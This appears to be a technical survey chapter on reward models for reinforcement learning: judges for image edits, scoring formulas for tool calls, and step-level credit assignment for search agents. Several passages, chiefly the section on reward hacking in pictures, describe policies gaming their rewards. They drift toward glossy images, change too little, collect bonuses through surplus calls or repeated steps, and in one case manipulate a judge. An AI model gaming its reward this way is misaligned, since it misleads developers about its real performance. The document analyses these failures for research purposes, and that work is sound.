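An edit should change what the user asked for and leave everything else alone. Suppose the instruction is to make the car in a street photograph red, and a judge gives marks out of 10 for following the instruction, preserving the rest of the photograph and picture quality. A policy that returns the photograph untouched gets 0, 10 and 10, an average of 6.7. A decent attempt with marks of 7, 7 and 6 has the same average, so a policy trained on the average could learn that returning the photograph untouched is a safe choice.

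EditScore, the judge that Luo and colleagues built, therefore multiplies. Its reward is

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{SC}} \cdot S_{\text{PQ}}}$$

where $S_{\text{SC}}$ (semantic consistency) covers both the instruction and the preservation of the rest, and $S_{\text{PQ}}$ is perceptual quality. An untouched photograph with a semantic consistency of 0 gets 0 however good it looks. Marks of 9 and 4 give 6, slightly less than their average of 6.5.

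The formula doesn't help with the opposite failure, where the policy paints the car red but also redraws half the street. The judge has to detect the extra changes by comparing the edited picture with the original in detail, and judges are worse at this than at checking whether the edit followed the instruction. In Luo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 67.3% of pairs about which edit followed the instruction better, but on only 60.2% about which edit preserved more of the original.

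### Labels from a model or from people

To train EditScore, Luo and colleagues collected edits by several models, had GPT-4.1 write reasons and scores for them, and dropped the instructions that no model could carry out or for which all the edits scored about the same. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the resulting 70,000 samples. Like GPT-4.1, EditScore writes its reasons before its score, which raised the smallest version's accuracy from 62.1% to 65.9%.

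*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on human grades of image edits. Trained annotators graded seven edits for each of 9,557 instructions. They gave each edit two grades from 1 to 4, one for following the instruction without changing anything else and one for visual quality. The grades yielded more than 200,000 preference pairs. Annotators agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

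EditReward predicts a mean and a spread for each of the two qualities, rather than a single number, so that it can represent uncertainty about a close call. If two edits tie overall but each is better in one respect, the training data includes the pair twice, once with each edit as the winner. Wu and colleagues report that averaging the two means works better than adding them (64.0% against 59.6% on GenAI-Bench, an older benchmark). But for given means, a sum and an average rank two pictures in the same order. The gap must come from how training went, so differences of four points between versions of this model are weak evidence about the design.

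Training on people's choices raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model's agreement with human choices on GenAI-Bench pairs from 40.5% to 64.0%. A version of EditReward based on Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B reached 65.7%, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5. Ranking more than two edits is much harder. When Wu and colleagues tested judges on sets of four edits, none got every pairwise relation right in more than 14% of cases. GRPO compares a dozen pictures at once, though it doesn't need a perfect ranking.

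Both teams named their benchmark EditReward-Bench. On Luo and colleagues' version, EditScore's largest model got 70.3% of the pairs right on overall quality, about the same as GPT-4.1 (70.5%). It got 76.3% right when it graded each edit four times and averaged the scores. GPT-5 got 75.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without training for this task, got 62.1%.

Part of the gain from averaging probably comes from having fewer ties. The benchmark counts a pair as correct only if the better edit gets a strictly higher score, so a judge that gives both edits an 8 is marked wrong. This would also explain how Qwen2.5-VL-72B could get only 43.5% on preservation, which is below chance. Averaging four scores breaks many ties, which also helps in training with GRPO.

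### Training an editor with the reward

Luo and colleagues then used several judges as the reward for OmniGen2, an open image editor. The table shows the results on GEdit-Bench and on ImgEdit, a second editing benchmark with a five-point scale. Both versions of EditScore averaged four scores per picture.

| Reward used in training | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit overall | ImgEdit |
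|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 | 3.63 |
| EditScore (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 | 3.62 |

A small specialized judge did about as well as GPT-4.1, which would be expensive to query for every picture. The same reward improved a different editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, from 6.15 to 6.87. Training with Qwen2.5-VL-72B was unstable but still produced most of the improvement on ImgEdit, so Luo and colleagues go too far when they write that even the largest open general models fail to provide a useful signal.

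In the EditScore paper, GPT-5 is the more accurate judge, but an EditScore trained on GPT-4.1's labels led to a slightly better editor than one trained on GPT-5's (6.38 against 6.29 when GPT-4.1 graded the edits, and 5.83 against 5.77 when GPT-5 did). The paper attributes this to GPT-4.1's more widely spread scores. Spread alone can't be the reason, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so stretching all the scores by the same factor would leave the advantages unchanged. Wider scores would help if they meant fewer ties, or larger gaps compared with the judge's random errors. The difference is also small enough that a second run might reverse it.

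Wu and colleagues used EditReward to choose training data instead. They scored 46,000 example edits with it and fine-tuned the editor Step1X-Edit on the best 20,000. With English instructions, the editor's GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.44 to 7.09, while training on all the examples raised it only to 6.78. With Chinese instructions, the score barely changed (6.98 before, 7.00 after), but training on all the examples lowered it to 6.58. Perceptual quality fell slightly in both languages, so the improvement came from following instructions better. EditReward had learned from edits made using GEdit-Bench's 606 instructions, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test.

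### Judges that write a rubric first

EditScore and EditReward apply the same criteria to every edit. Two newer judges first write a rubric for each case. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes two pictures together, lists the criteria that matter, weights each one, scores both pictures from 0 to 4 on each, and adds up the weighted scores. For the red car, it might give weights of 0.5 to the colour, 0.3 to an unchanged street and 0.2 to realism. An edit that scores 4, 2 and 3 gets a total of 3.2. Another, with a weaker red but an unchanged street, scores 3, 4 and 3 and wins with 3.3.

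Kan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate the training examples. For about 62,000 pairs of images, they gave the model the image people had preferred and prompted it for a rubric and scores that led to that choice. This bases the verdicts on human preference, but a model given the answer may produce reasons that no rater had in mind.

After learning to imitate these examples, RubricRM went through GRPO with the reward

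$$R = \sum_{i} w_i\, b_i\, \phi_i, \qquad b_i = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_i^{\text{pred}} - \Delta_i^{\text{gt}}|}{8}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two pictures' scores on that item, as predicted by the model (pred) or given in the example (gt). The factor $\phi_i$ is 1 if the two differences have the same sign or are both zero, 0.6 if only one is zero, and 0.1 if they have opposite signs. If the first picture leads by 2 points in the example, predicting that it leads by 1 contributes 0.875 times the weight, while predicting that it trails by 1 contributes about 0.06 times the weight. Most of the improvement came from imitation. On the editing half of Multimodal RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 73.8% with imitation and then to 75.4% with GRPO.

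*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Thinking Reward Model (TRM), which grades one picture at a time. The model writes yes-or-no questions about the prompt, the visual quality and either the aesthetics (for a new picture) or the preservation of the original (for an edit). It then answers them, summarizes the answers and gives a score. Its training used about 48,000 cases with expert-reviewed rubrics, then about 4,000 preference pairs.

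The preference pairs caused a problem at first. Under a Bradley-Terry reward, a judge that correctly gives two edits an 8 and a 5 can always earn more by widening the gap, so its scores drifted towards the ends of the scale and no longer separated good edits from excellent ones. Bai and colleagues replaced this reward with one that stops increasing once the gap is wide enough. The judge grades both edited pictures several times. Each grade for the better picture earns 1 if it exceeds the worse picture's average by a set margin, and 0 otherwise. Each grade for the worse picture likewise earns 1 if it falls below the better picture's average by that margin.

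Written reasons can also be wrong or useless. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, had raters grade about 114,000 model-written assessments of edits for logic, accuracy and usefulness. They trained a reward model on these grades and used it to train a judge, weighting accuracy at 0.4 and logic and usefulness at 0.3 each. This reward improves the judge's explanations, so any benefit for an image editor would be indirect.

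### How good are the judges now?

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 human-labelled comparisons of generated pictures and 1,000 of edits. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) adds 2,251 comparisons of edits. Many of its pairs are two attempts by the same editing model at the same instruction, which makes them closer to the comparisons a judge makes during training. They also include harder tasks, such as solving a puzzle in the picture. Five annotators had to agree on every pair.

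The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people. The Multimodal RewardBench 2 figures come from the tests by Kan and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, except ImageReward's, which comes from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, new pictures | RewardBench 2, edits | EditReward-Compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 54.0 | – | – |
| PickScore | 57.6 | – | – |
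| HPSv3 | 60.2 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 50.4 | 55.2 | 36.2 |
| EditScore, 7B | – | 51.3 to 55.6 | 49.1 |
| EditReward, 7B | – | 67.2 | 56.0 |
| TRM, 9B | 67.9 | 58.2 | – |
| RubricRM, 9B | 72.0 | 75.4 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 74.3 |

Even the best of these judges disagree with people on about a quarter of the pairs. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* concludes that general multimodal models do better than open reward models trained on preferences. This is true of recent models such as Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and which gets 71.8% when it reasons before answering. But Qwen3.6-27B is newer and larger than the model that EditReward and EditScore were built on. That base model gets 36.2%, and both reward models improved a lot on it through training. Several general models, including Qwen3-VL-8B (46.5%), do worse than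 EditReward. These results suggest that a reward model needs rebuilding whenever a better base model appears.

EditReward is still ahead of general models in one respect, judging pairs that differ in visual quality. It agrees with people on 63.7% of these pairs, compared with 44.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and no more than 59% for any general model. People's choices may contain information about what looks good that general models lack. EditReward's fine-grained scores also rarely tie, which could explain part of the gap.

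How a judge compares pictures matters as much as its training. RubricRM and TRM both start from Qwen3.5-9B. On the edits in RewardBench 2, that model got 64.4% right when it saw both pictures together in Kan and colleagues' test, and 30.9% when it graded each alone in Bai and colleagues' test. TRM, which grades each picture alone, therefore improved more from its starting point than RubricRM did, although it ends up 17 points lower. A judge that needs to see two pictures is awkward for training with GRPO, since a group of 12 pictures makes 66 pairs. The wording of a judge's instructions also matters, as more detailed instructions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on EditReward-Compass by about 13 points.

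TRM also shows that a reward model with higher benchmark accuracy doesn't necessarily train a better editor. On the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, it beats the 72-billion-parameter EditScore by 77.3% to 70.3%. But when Bai and colleagues trained the editor SenseNova-U1.5 with each as the reward, the results were almost identical: 4.52 and 4.51 on ImgEdit, up from 4.30, and 8.33 and 8.31 on GEdit-Bench, up from 8.20. TRM's advantage here is that it has an eighth of the parameters. It did help weaker editors more, raising BAGEL from 6.95 to 7.57. TRM's results on EditReward-Compass (64.0% for instructions and 66.0% for preservation) are hard to interpret because its training data drew on Edit-Compass, the source of that benchmark's instructions.

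### Pictures drawn by code

A language model can also make an image by writing code, such as HTML for a web page or SVG for a drawing. A renderer turns the code into an image, and the reward for that image applies to the tokens of the code. The policy is an ordinary language model, so GRPO works without the added noise. The reward doesn't depend on how the model wrote the code, which is useful because many different programs can draw the same image.

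If the code crashes, the reward is zero. If there is a target, such as a screenshot of the page to reproduce, a program can compare the rendered image with it. Comparing them pixel by pixel works poorly, because a blank image matches 90% of the pixels of a page that is 90% white, while a faithful copy with its text shifted down by a line could match fewer. A measure that compares the content of the images, or a judge that looks at both, handles small shifts better. Without a target, a judge can grade a screenshot of the result against the request, as Kimi K2.5's judges do when they grade the appearance of finished documents. A screenshot can't show whether a button works, so a web page also needs to be tested by a program that clicks its buttons.

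Some editing tasks also have a computable answer. Edit-Compass includes puzzles drawn by a Python program, such as marking the shortest path through a grid, and an algorithm computes the solution. A reward could in principle compare the edit with that solution, but most editors are too weak to learn from it. On a scale that starts at 1, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 3.61 for following the instructions in these puzzles, and no open editor scored above 1.57. With a right-or-wrong reward, nearly every group of edits sampled from an open editor would receive all zeros.

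### Reward hacking in pictures

If a learned score gives glossy, high-contrast pictures a small bonus on every prompt, the glossier pictures in each group tend to have positive advantages. Learning to draw three apples raises the score on few other prompts, but gloss raises it on all of them, so gloss can quickly build up until even a request for a faded watercolour produces a glossy picture. Benchmarks that grade each picture separately can miss this. Detecting it requires generating several pictures for the same prompt and measuring how much they differ.

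Training with a weak judge can also improve one quality while making another worse. In the OmniGen2 experiment, using the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge raised semantic consistency from 6.72 to 6.87 but lowered perceptual quality from 7.20 to 6.86, and the overall score fell slightly. Training with EditScore, which is built on the same model, improved both qualities.

Image-editing models can also learn to change too little. Luo and colleagues report that their policy beat the one trained with GPT-4.1 on EmuEdit, a benchmark outside the training data. They base this on two measures of similarity between the edited picture and the original (0.900 against 0.884, and 0.870 against 0.843), which a model can raise by changing less. The policy's score for how well the result fits the requested description was 0.310, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.309. The policy was still making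 edits, since its scores for following instructions rose on GEdit-Bench, but the EmuEdit result is weak evidence that it edits better.

The remedies are mostly the same as for text. Luo and colleagues used a KL penalty, and averaging four scores per picture made learning faster and the final editor better. The variation in rewards within a group is another sign to watch. After 300 steps with SenseNova-U1.5, this variation had fallen by 50.5% with the large EditScore and by 14.9% with TRM. A fall can mean that the pictures have all become good, that they have become alike, or that the judge can no longer distinguish them, so a developer still has to look at the pictures.

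*Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues that a frozen judge with explicit criteria makes reward hacking less likely. Explicit criteria should help when a judge tends to prefer glossy images, because a judge using a rubric that asks for a faded watercolour would give a glossy picture a lower score. Freezing the judge is less reassuring, because the Llama policy that learned to manipulate its judge in the text experiments also trained against a frozen one. A judge that doesn't change gives the policy more time to find a weakness.

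## What makes a single tool call good, and how is it scored?

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a calculator or a booking system. The prompt describes what each available tool does and which arguments it takes. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the function's name and a value for each argument. A program reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation.

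Suppose a user wants to know the temperature in Oslo in Celsius and which hotels there have room for two. Two calls would answer this:

- `get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="celsius")`
- `find_hotels(city="Oslo", guests=2)`

The model can leave out a bracket, so the program can't parse the call. It can pick the wrong tool, such as `find_restaurants`, or the right tool with a wrong argument, such as `guests=3`. It can add an unnecessary call to `find_flights`. If the user only writes "thanks", any call is a mistake.

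In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 wrong answers from a pool of 25 models. Of these, 650 had a wrong argument value, 403 named the wrong function, 245 had the wrong number of calls and only 15 had the wrong format. Nearly half of the wrong answers came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, so stronger models may make these errors in different proportions.

### Partial credit, or all or nothing

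If the training data includes reference calls, a program can score an answer without running any tools. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, used the reward

$$R = \max(0,\; 0.2f + 0.3n + 0.5a - 0.1s)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the program can read the calls; otherwise the whole reward is 0. The program pairs each reference call, where it can, with one of the model's calls to the same function, and $n$ is the share of reference calls it pairs. It scores each pair by the share of reference arguments with the right value, takes 25% off that score for each invented argument, and averages the scores to get $a$. The last term, $s$, counts the surplus calls. If the right response is to make no call, the model gets 1 for making none and 0 otherwise.

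Suppose the model makes both Oslo calls but writes `guests=3`, and adds a call to `find_flights`. Both names match, so $n$ is 1. The weather call has all its arguments right and the hotel call half of them, so $a$ is 0.75. The extra call subtracts 0.1, so the reward is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.375 − 0.1 = 0.775. An all-or-nothing reward, like the one in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, would be 0. Partial credit can still rank the rollouts in a GRPO group when they all contain mistakes.

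Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, split the reward into two parts. The format part is 1 if the model's reasoning, calls and reply appear in the required order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness part runs from −3 to 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{1 + G + K} - 3$$

where $G$ is the number of reference calls and $K$ their total number of arguments. The first term, $r_{\text{name}}$, is the number of tool names that the answer and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either. The second applies the same ratio to the argument names of each reference call and adds up the results, and the third counts the correct values. The flawed Oslo answer gets (2/3 + 2 + 3)/7 = 0.81, which becomes 1.86. With the format point, its total is 2.86 out of 4.

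A third design, from *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), gives no credit for arguments unless the tool is right. The right tool scores 0.4, the right set of argument names adds 0.3, and getting every value right as well adds the last 0.3. The program averages these scores over the reference calls and adds a small format term.

The table applies the published formulas to four answers to the Oslo request, leaving out the small format term in the gated reward.

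| Answer | Weighted shares (max. 1) | ToolRL (max. 4) | Gated by tool name (max. 1) | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both calls correct | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One wrong value and a surplus call | 0.78 | 2.86 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Weather call only | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Restaurants instead of hotels, same arguments | 0.85 | 3.43 | 0.50 | 0 |

The weighted shares rank the second answer last, although it is the only one of the three flawed answers that searches for hotels. This happens because $a$ averages over paired calls only, so a missing call lowers the score by just 0.15. If a policy's expected share of correct arguments in the hotel call is below 40%, it would score higher by skipping the call. The ToolRL formula penalizes missing calls heavily but scores the restaurant search leniently, because it counts arguments attached to the wrong tool. Liu and colleagues designed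 their gate to prevent such arguments from counting.

The gated reward doesn't penalize surplus calls, so a policy could search for hotels with one, two and three guests and get full credit for the best match. ToolRL has the same problem when the extra calls go to a tool already in use. Models trained with these rewards still improved on tests that count a surplus call as an error, so surplus calls evidently didn't become the norm.

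### Does partial credit train better models?

The main test here is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which covers single requests, longer conversations and requests that none of the available tools can answer. Qian and colleagues trained three models twice, once with their full reward and once with a version that gave credit only for an exact match. The exact-match version lowered the BFCL score from 46.2% to 36.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 44.1% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but by only 1.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

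The two larger drops have different causes. The small Qwen model still wrote calls about as well as before, but it recognized only 12% of the requests that needed no tool, down from 56%. The Llama model recognized these requests as well as before but wrote worse calls. Partial credit seems to help, but not in the same way for every model.

Other changes to the reward also made the small Qwen model less accurate about when to call a tool. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning lowered its BFCL score to 33.2%, and it then correctly identified fewer than 5% of the requests that needed no tool. Narrowing the range of the correctness reward to −1 to 1, which gave format relatively more weight, lowered the score to 39.5%. That change lowered the two larger models' scores by less than two points.

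Liu and colleagues compared the three kinds of reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using the same 4,000 training examples. API-Bank is a second test of tool use.

| Reward | BFCL | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0 | 62.5 |
| All or nothing | 53.9 | 60.5 |
| ToolRL | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| Gated by tool name | 59.6 | 66.7 |

Both partial-credit rewards beat the all-or-nothing one on both tests. The gate adds about two more points, a gain that could plausibly disappear in another training run. The full method scored 62.9% and 72.2%, but it also changed which examples the model trained on, so the reward explains only part of that result.

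### Supervised training or reinforcement learning?

A developer with reference calls could also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce them. Qian and colleagues found that this worked much worse than reinforcement learning. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.4% on BFCL after reinforcement learning with GRPO and 36.5% after supervised fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples, which was lower than its score without either kind of training.

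Laskar and colleagues came close to the opposite result. They trained six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public collections of tool calls (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and on a mixture of all three. When the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, supervised training did best in 15 of 18 comparisons. It raised the smallest model's score on xLAM from 66.0% to 85.6%, above the 78.3% that the largest model scored without this training.

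The table shows the share of xLAM test questions answered exactly right, averaged over the six model sizes. In the last column, half of the data went to each stage.

| Training data | Supervised | GRPO | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| xLAM | 87.8 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| ToolACE | 75.3 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| Glaive | 64.8 | 76.5 | 65.1 |
| Mixture | 82.5 | 81.6 | 82.2 |

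The choice of data mattered at least as much as the method. After training on Glaive, the GRPO models were almost 12 points ahead of the supervised ones. After training on ToolACE, they were almost 13 points behind, and worse than untrained models. ToolACE's many examples that need no call don't seem to explain this by teaching the GRPO policies to hold back on xLAM, where every example needs a call, because such examples make up 56% of ToolACE and an even larger share of Glaive, 73%. Training on the mixture avoided the bad outcomes under all three methods.

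Laskar and colleagues report that in tests on a different collection, GRPO did best in 29 of 54 comparisons and supervised training in 19, with an average gap of less than one point. These figures understate GRPO's advantage because 18 of the comparisons involve models trained on the mixture, which includes data from every test's own collection. In the other 36, GRPO was the clear winner 25 times and led supervised training by an average of 1.4 points.

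The kind of supervised training may explain part of the disagreement with ToolRL. Laskar and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. When they instead updated all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model, its scores on the three collections it had trained on fell from 88.0%, 30.4% and 47.6% to 80.4%, 22.8% and 44.1%. GRPO scored higher than this version on all three, with 83.3%, 25.5% and 46.1%. GRPO also needs much more computation per example, which they don't adjust for.

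### Two reward models called ToolRM

Matching requires a reference call. For requests without one, developers need a model that can judge a call from the request and the list of tools. Two teams each published such a model in autumn 2025, and both named it ToolRM.

The first, from IBM, is a preference reward model with 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters. To get wrong calls for training, Agarwal and colleagues gave requests from public datasets to 11 open models and kept the answers that differed from the reference. They replaced the names of functions and arguments with random strings so that the models couldn't recite calls they had memorized. They ended up with 180,000 pairs, each containing the reference call and a wrong call made by one of the models.

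The second, from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, writes out its reasoning and then picks the better of two answers. For *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) had five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to the same conversations. A program scored each response from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the reference, giving 0 to any response with the wrong number of calls. The team then paired responses with different scores, so even the preferred response can contain mistakes, which makes the task harder than telling a right answer from a wrong one. They trained Qwen3 models on about 30,000 pairs using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for picking the higher-scoring response. An earlier version that scored one response at a time learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls.

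Each team also built a benchmark from BFCL. IBM's FC-RewardBench pairs the 1,500 wrong answers described above with correct ones. The two larger IBM models beat all eight general reward models and all six AI judges in the comparison, although every judge scored above 80%. The IBM models had an advantage because almost three quarters of the benchmark's wrong answers came from models that had also supplied mistakes for ToolRM's training.

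Li and colleagues considered those mistakes too easy to spot and built TRBench-BFCL, which has 2,983 pairs with mistakes by seven stronger models and includes longer conversations. A judge has to pick the correct answer in both possible orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised their best model, which has 4 billion parameters, from 57.6% to 71.9%, while Claude 4 Sonnet got 64.2%. InternLM2-7B-Reward, an ordinary reward model trained on general preferences, got 71.2%, but its test was easier. It scores each answer separately, so the order can't affect its choice and guessing would score 50%.

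### What the reward models are good for

Both teams used their models to select among answers. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 32 answers per request and kept the one with the highest score. This raised the smallest Qwen3 model's average over five benchmarks from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that a model with 50 times as many parameters reached with a single answer. Stronger models gained much less. On BFCL, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved from 69.2% to 70.6% with the largest ToolRM but fell to 68.3% with the mid-sized one.

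Selection also led to more tool calls where none was appropriate. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on BFCL's single requests, these mistakes rose from 185 to 210, although total errors fell from 742 to 573. Only 10,000 of the 180,000 training pairs dealt with such cases, which may be too few.

IBM's ToolRM can also filter training data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 16,000 examples gave an average score of 61.0% over six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the 8,000 examples that ToolRM scored highest gave 62.5%, and a random 8,000 gave 58.4%.

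The gains from the Qwen team's model are smaller. Using it to choose among sampled answers raised scores on ACEBench, another tool-use test, by up to 3.2 points. When a 4-billion-parameter model revised its calls using ToolRM's criticism, its accuracy rose by 11.4 points, but criticism from the same judge before training raised it by 9.4. Training also cut the average critique from 3,211 tokens to 1,111.

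Neither team used its model as the reward for training a policy. The IBM benchmark seems to be a good guide for selection, since accuracy on it had an average correlation of 0.84 with the results of choosing among 32 answers. Benchmark accuracy was a poorer guide for training with the text and image judges, and the same may be true here, because a policy in training can learn to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

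### When several calls would do

A hotel search for "Oslo, Norway" may return the same hotels as one for "Oslo", yet a program that compares the two strings counts the first as wrong. Laskar and colleagues ignore capital letters and treat the text "2" as the number 2, but no list of exceptions can cover every equivalent call. Their reward reduces the penalty for such mismatches by giving partial credit. If the hotel search were the only call needed, the "Oslo, Norway" version would earn 0.75, compared with 0 under an all-or-nothing reward.

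These errors are systematic, so training can teach the policy the habits of whoever wrote the references. The errors also affect the reward models. Agarwal and colleagues label every answer that differs from the reference as a mistake, so their bad examples probably include some valid calls. Li and colleagues discard requests for which none of the five models matched the reference, because the reference may be wrong. This removes some bad labels, but presumably also some of the hardest requests.

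The scores on Glaive suggest the problem could be common. After supervised training on that collection, the 0.6-billion-parameter model got 44.9% of the test questions exactly right and the 32-billion-parameter model got 46.9%. If the remaining errors were mostly due to lack of ability, a model 50 times larger should have avoided more of them. Arbitrary or incomplete references would explain the plateau, although Laskar and colleagues didn't investigate this.

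BFCL is more flexible. For single requests, it accepts any answer from a set of correct ones. For longer conversations, it checks the tools' responses and the state of the system after the calls. A reward could also check results by running the hotel search both ways and comparing the lists. That requires a working copy of every tool, with data that doesn't change between the two searches.

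## How is a long run of tool use rewarded?

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly, using each result to choose the next call. Many tasks take dozens of calls. Matching every call against a reference, as in the Oslo example, rarely works for these tasks because many sequences of calls can complete the same task. Developers usually reward the final result instead, but then the model has to learn from a single number which of fifty or more steps helped.

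If each step of a fifty-step task has a 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the result, only 36% of runs succeed, and more than half of the failed runs contain exactly one mistake. In those runs, an outcome reward makes the 49 good steps less likely along with the mistake. This averages out because good steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, but only over many runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for agents, observes that outcome rewards become sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. Working out how much each step contributed is called credit assignment.

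### A search that failed at step 64

*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye et al., 2026) describes a search question with four conditions, whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe. The evidence includes the brand's use of ceramides, its purchase by L'Oréal, and the year L'Oréal's founder graduated. In one run, the agent found these facts but then went back to a wrong candidate and submitted a wrong answer at step 64.

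With an outcome reward, this run gets 0. If two of the eight rollouts in its group succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1.62 and each failure −0.54. Every step in the failed run gets −0.54, including the one where the model discovered the right ingredient.

Lu and colleagues score each step separately. A language model that knows the answer first searches the web for facts that connect the answer to the question, and finds six in this case. A judge then compares each step with those facts. A step starts with 1 point, gains 0.8 for each correct fact it finds or verifies and 0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate, and loses 0.8 for wrongly dismissing a correct fact. Submitting an answer adds or subtracts 1 point. A step's total must stay between 0 and 2.

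| Step | What the agent did | Step score | Advantage from the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Found ceramides and linked them to CeraVe | 1.8 | −0.54 |
| 35 | Verified L'Oréal's purchase and the graduation year | 2.0 (capped) | −0.54 |
| 56 | Abandoned CeraVe for a wrong candidate | 0.2 | −0.54 |
| 64 | Submitted a wrong answer | 0.0 | −0.54 |

After normalizing the scores within the group of rollouts, the method gives step $t$ the advantage

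$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \hat{R}_k$$

where $\hat{R}_k$ is the normalized score of step $k$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is 0.25. Each step therefore gets a quarter of the credit for the next one, a sixteenth of the credit for the one after that, and so on. If the wrong answer at step 64 has a normalized score of −2.5, it lowers the advantage of step 63 by 0.63 and that of step 61 by only 0.04. The final answer has practically no effect on step 22, so the judge's list of facts determines almost everything that the policy learns about the early search.

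### Do step rewards train better search agents?

Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and up to 200 steps per rollout. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 30.8% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that take long searches to find. Training with ordinary GRPO raised the score to 33.5%, while training with the step scores raised it to 37.3%. The step scores also beat ordinary GRPO by 2 to 5 points on the other four benchmarks. The comparison is fair because both versions started from the same model, but it covers only one model size.

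The scoring rules don't say that a fact counts only once, so an agent that verified L'Oréal's purchase in five separate steps could apparently collect the bonus five times. The policy trained with step scores ran longer searches than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. Lu and colleagues see this as better exploration, and the policy's higher accuracy supports that view, but some of the extra steps may be repetition.

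*PiCA* (2026) criticizes rewards that judge each step in isolation and bases its own on potential-based reward shaping, an older idea from reinforcement learning. In the simplest form, a step's reward is the change in the estimated chance of success. If finding the ingredient raises that chance from 10% to 30%, the step earns 0.2. Finding it again earns nothing because the chance stays the same. This chance is hard to estimate. Lu and colleagues describe one method that uses the policy's probability of producing the correct answer, but this estimate shifts whenever training changes the policy.

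A simpler approach adds small bonuses for good behavior during the run. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to send several search queries at once and then write notes on the results. The main reward is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The agent gets 0.1 more if it averages more than two queries per step, and another 0.1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in its notes. It gets these bonuses only if its final answer has some overlap with the correct one.

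A 3-billion-parameter model answered an average of 41.6% of questions correctly over seven benchmarks with the bonuses, compared with 39.7% without them. The condition on the answer should stop the agent from collecting bonuses for busywork, but a wrong answer can meet it. If the correct answer is "Eugène Schueller", an agent that answers "Eugène Delacroix" matches one of the two words, earns 0.5 and qualifies for both bonuses.

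Most of these methods need a known answer. Without one, a trained judge can assess individual steps. Li and colleagues' version of ToolRM, for example, compares two possible next calls in a conversation. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) is a benchmark for such judges, which are called process reward models. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes two more for search. One checks steps against principles such as relevance and consistency, and the other scores each query for novelty and usefulness. According to the paper, neither had been tested on BrowseComp-style questions, where credit for single steps should matter most.

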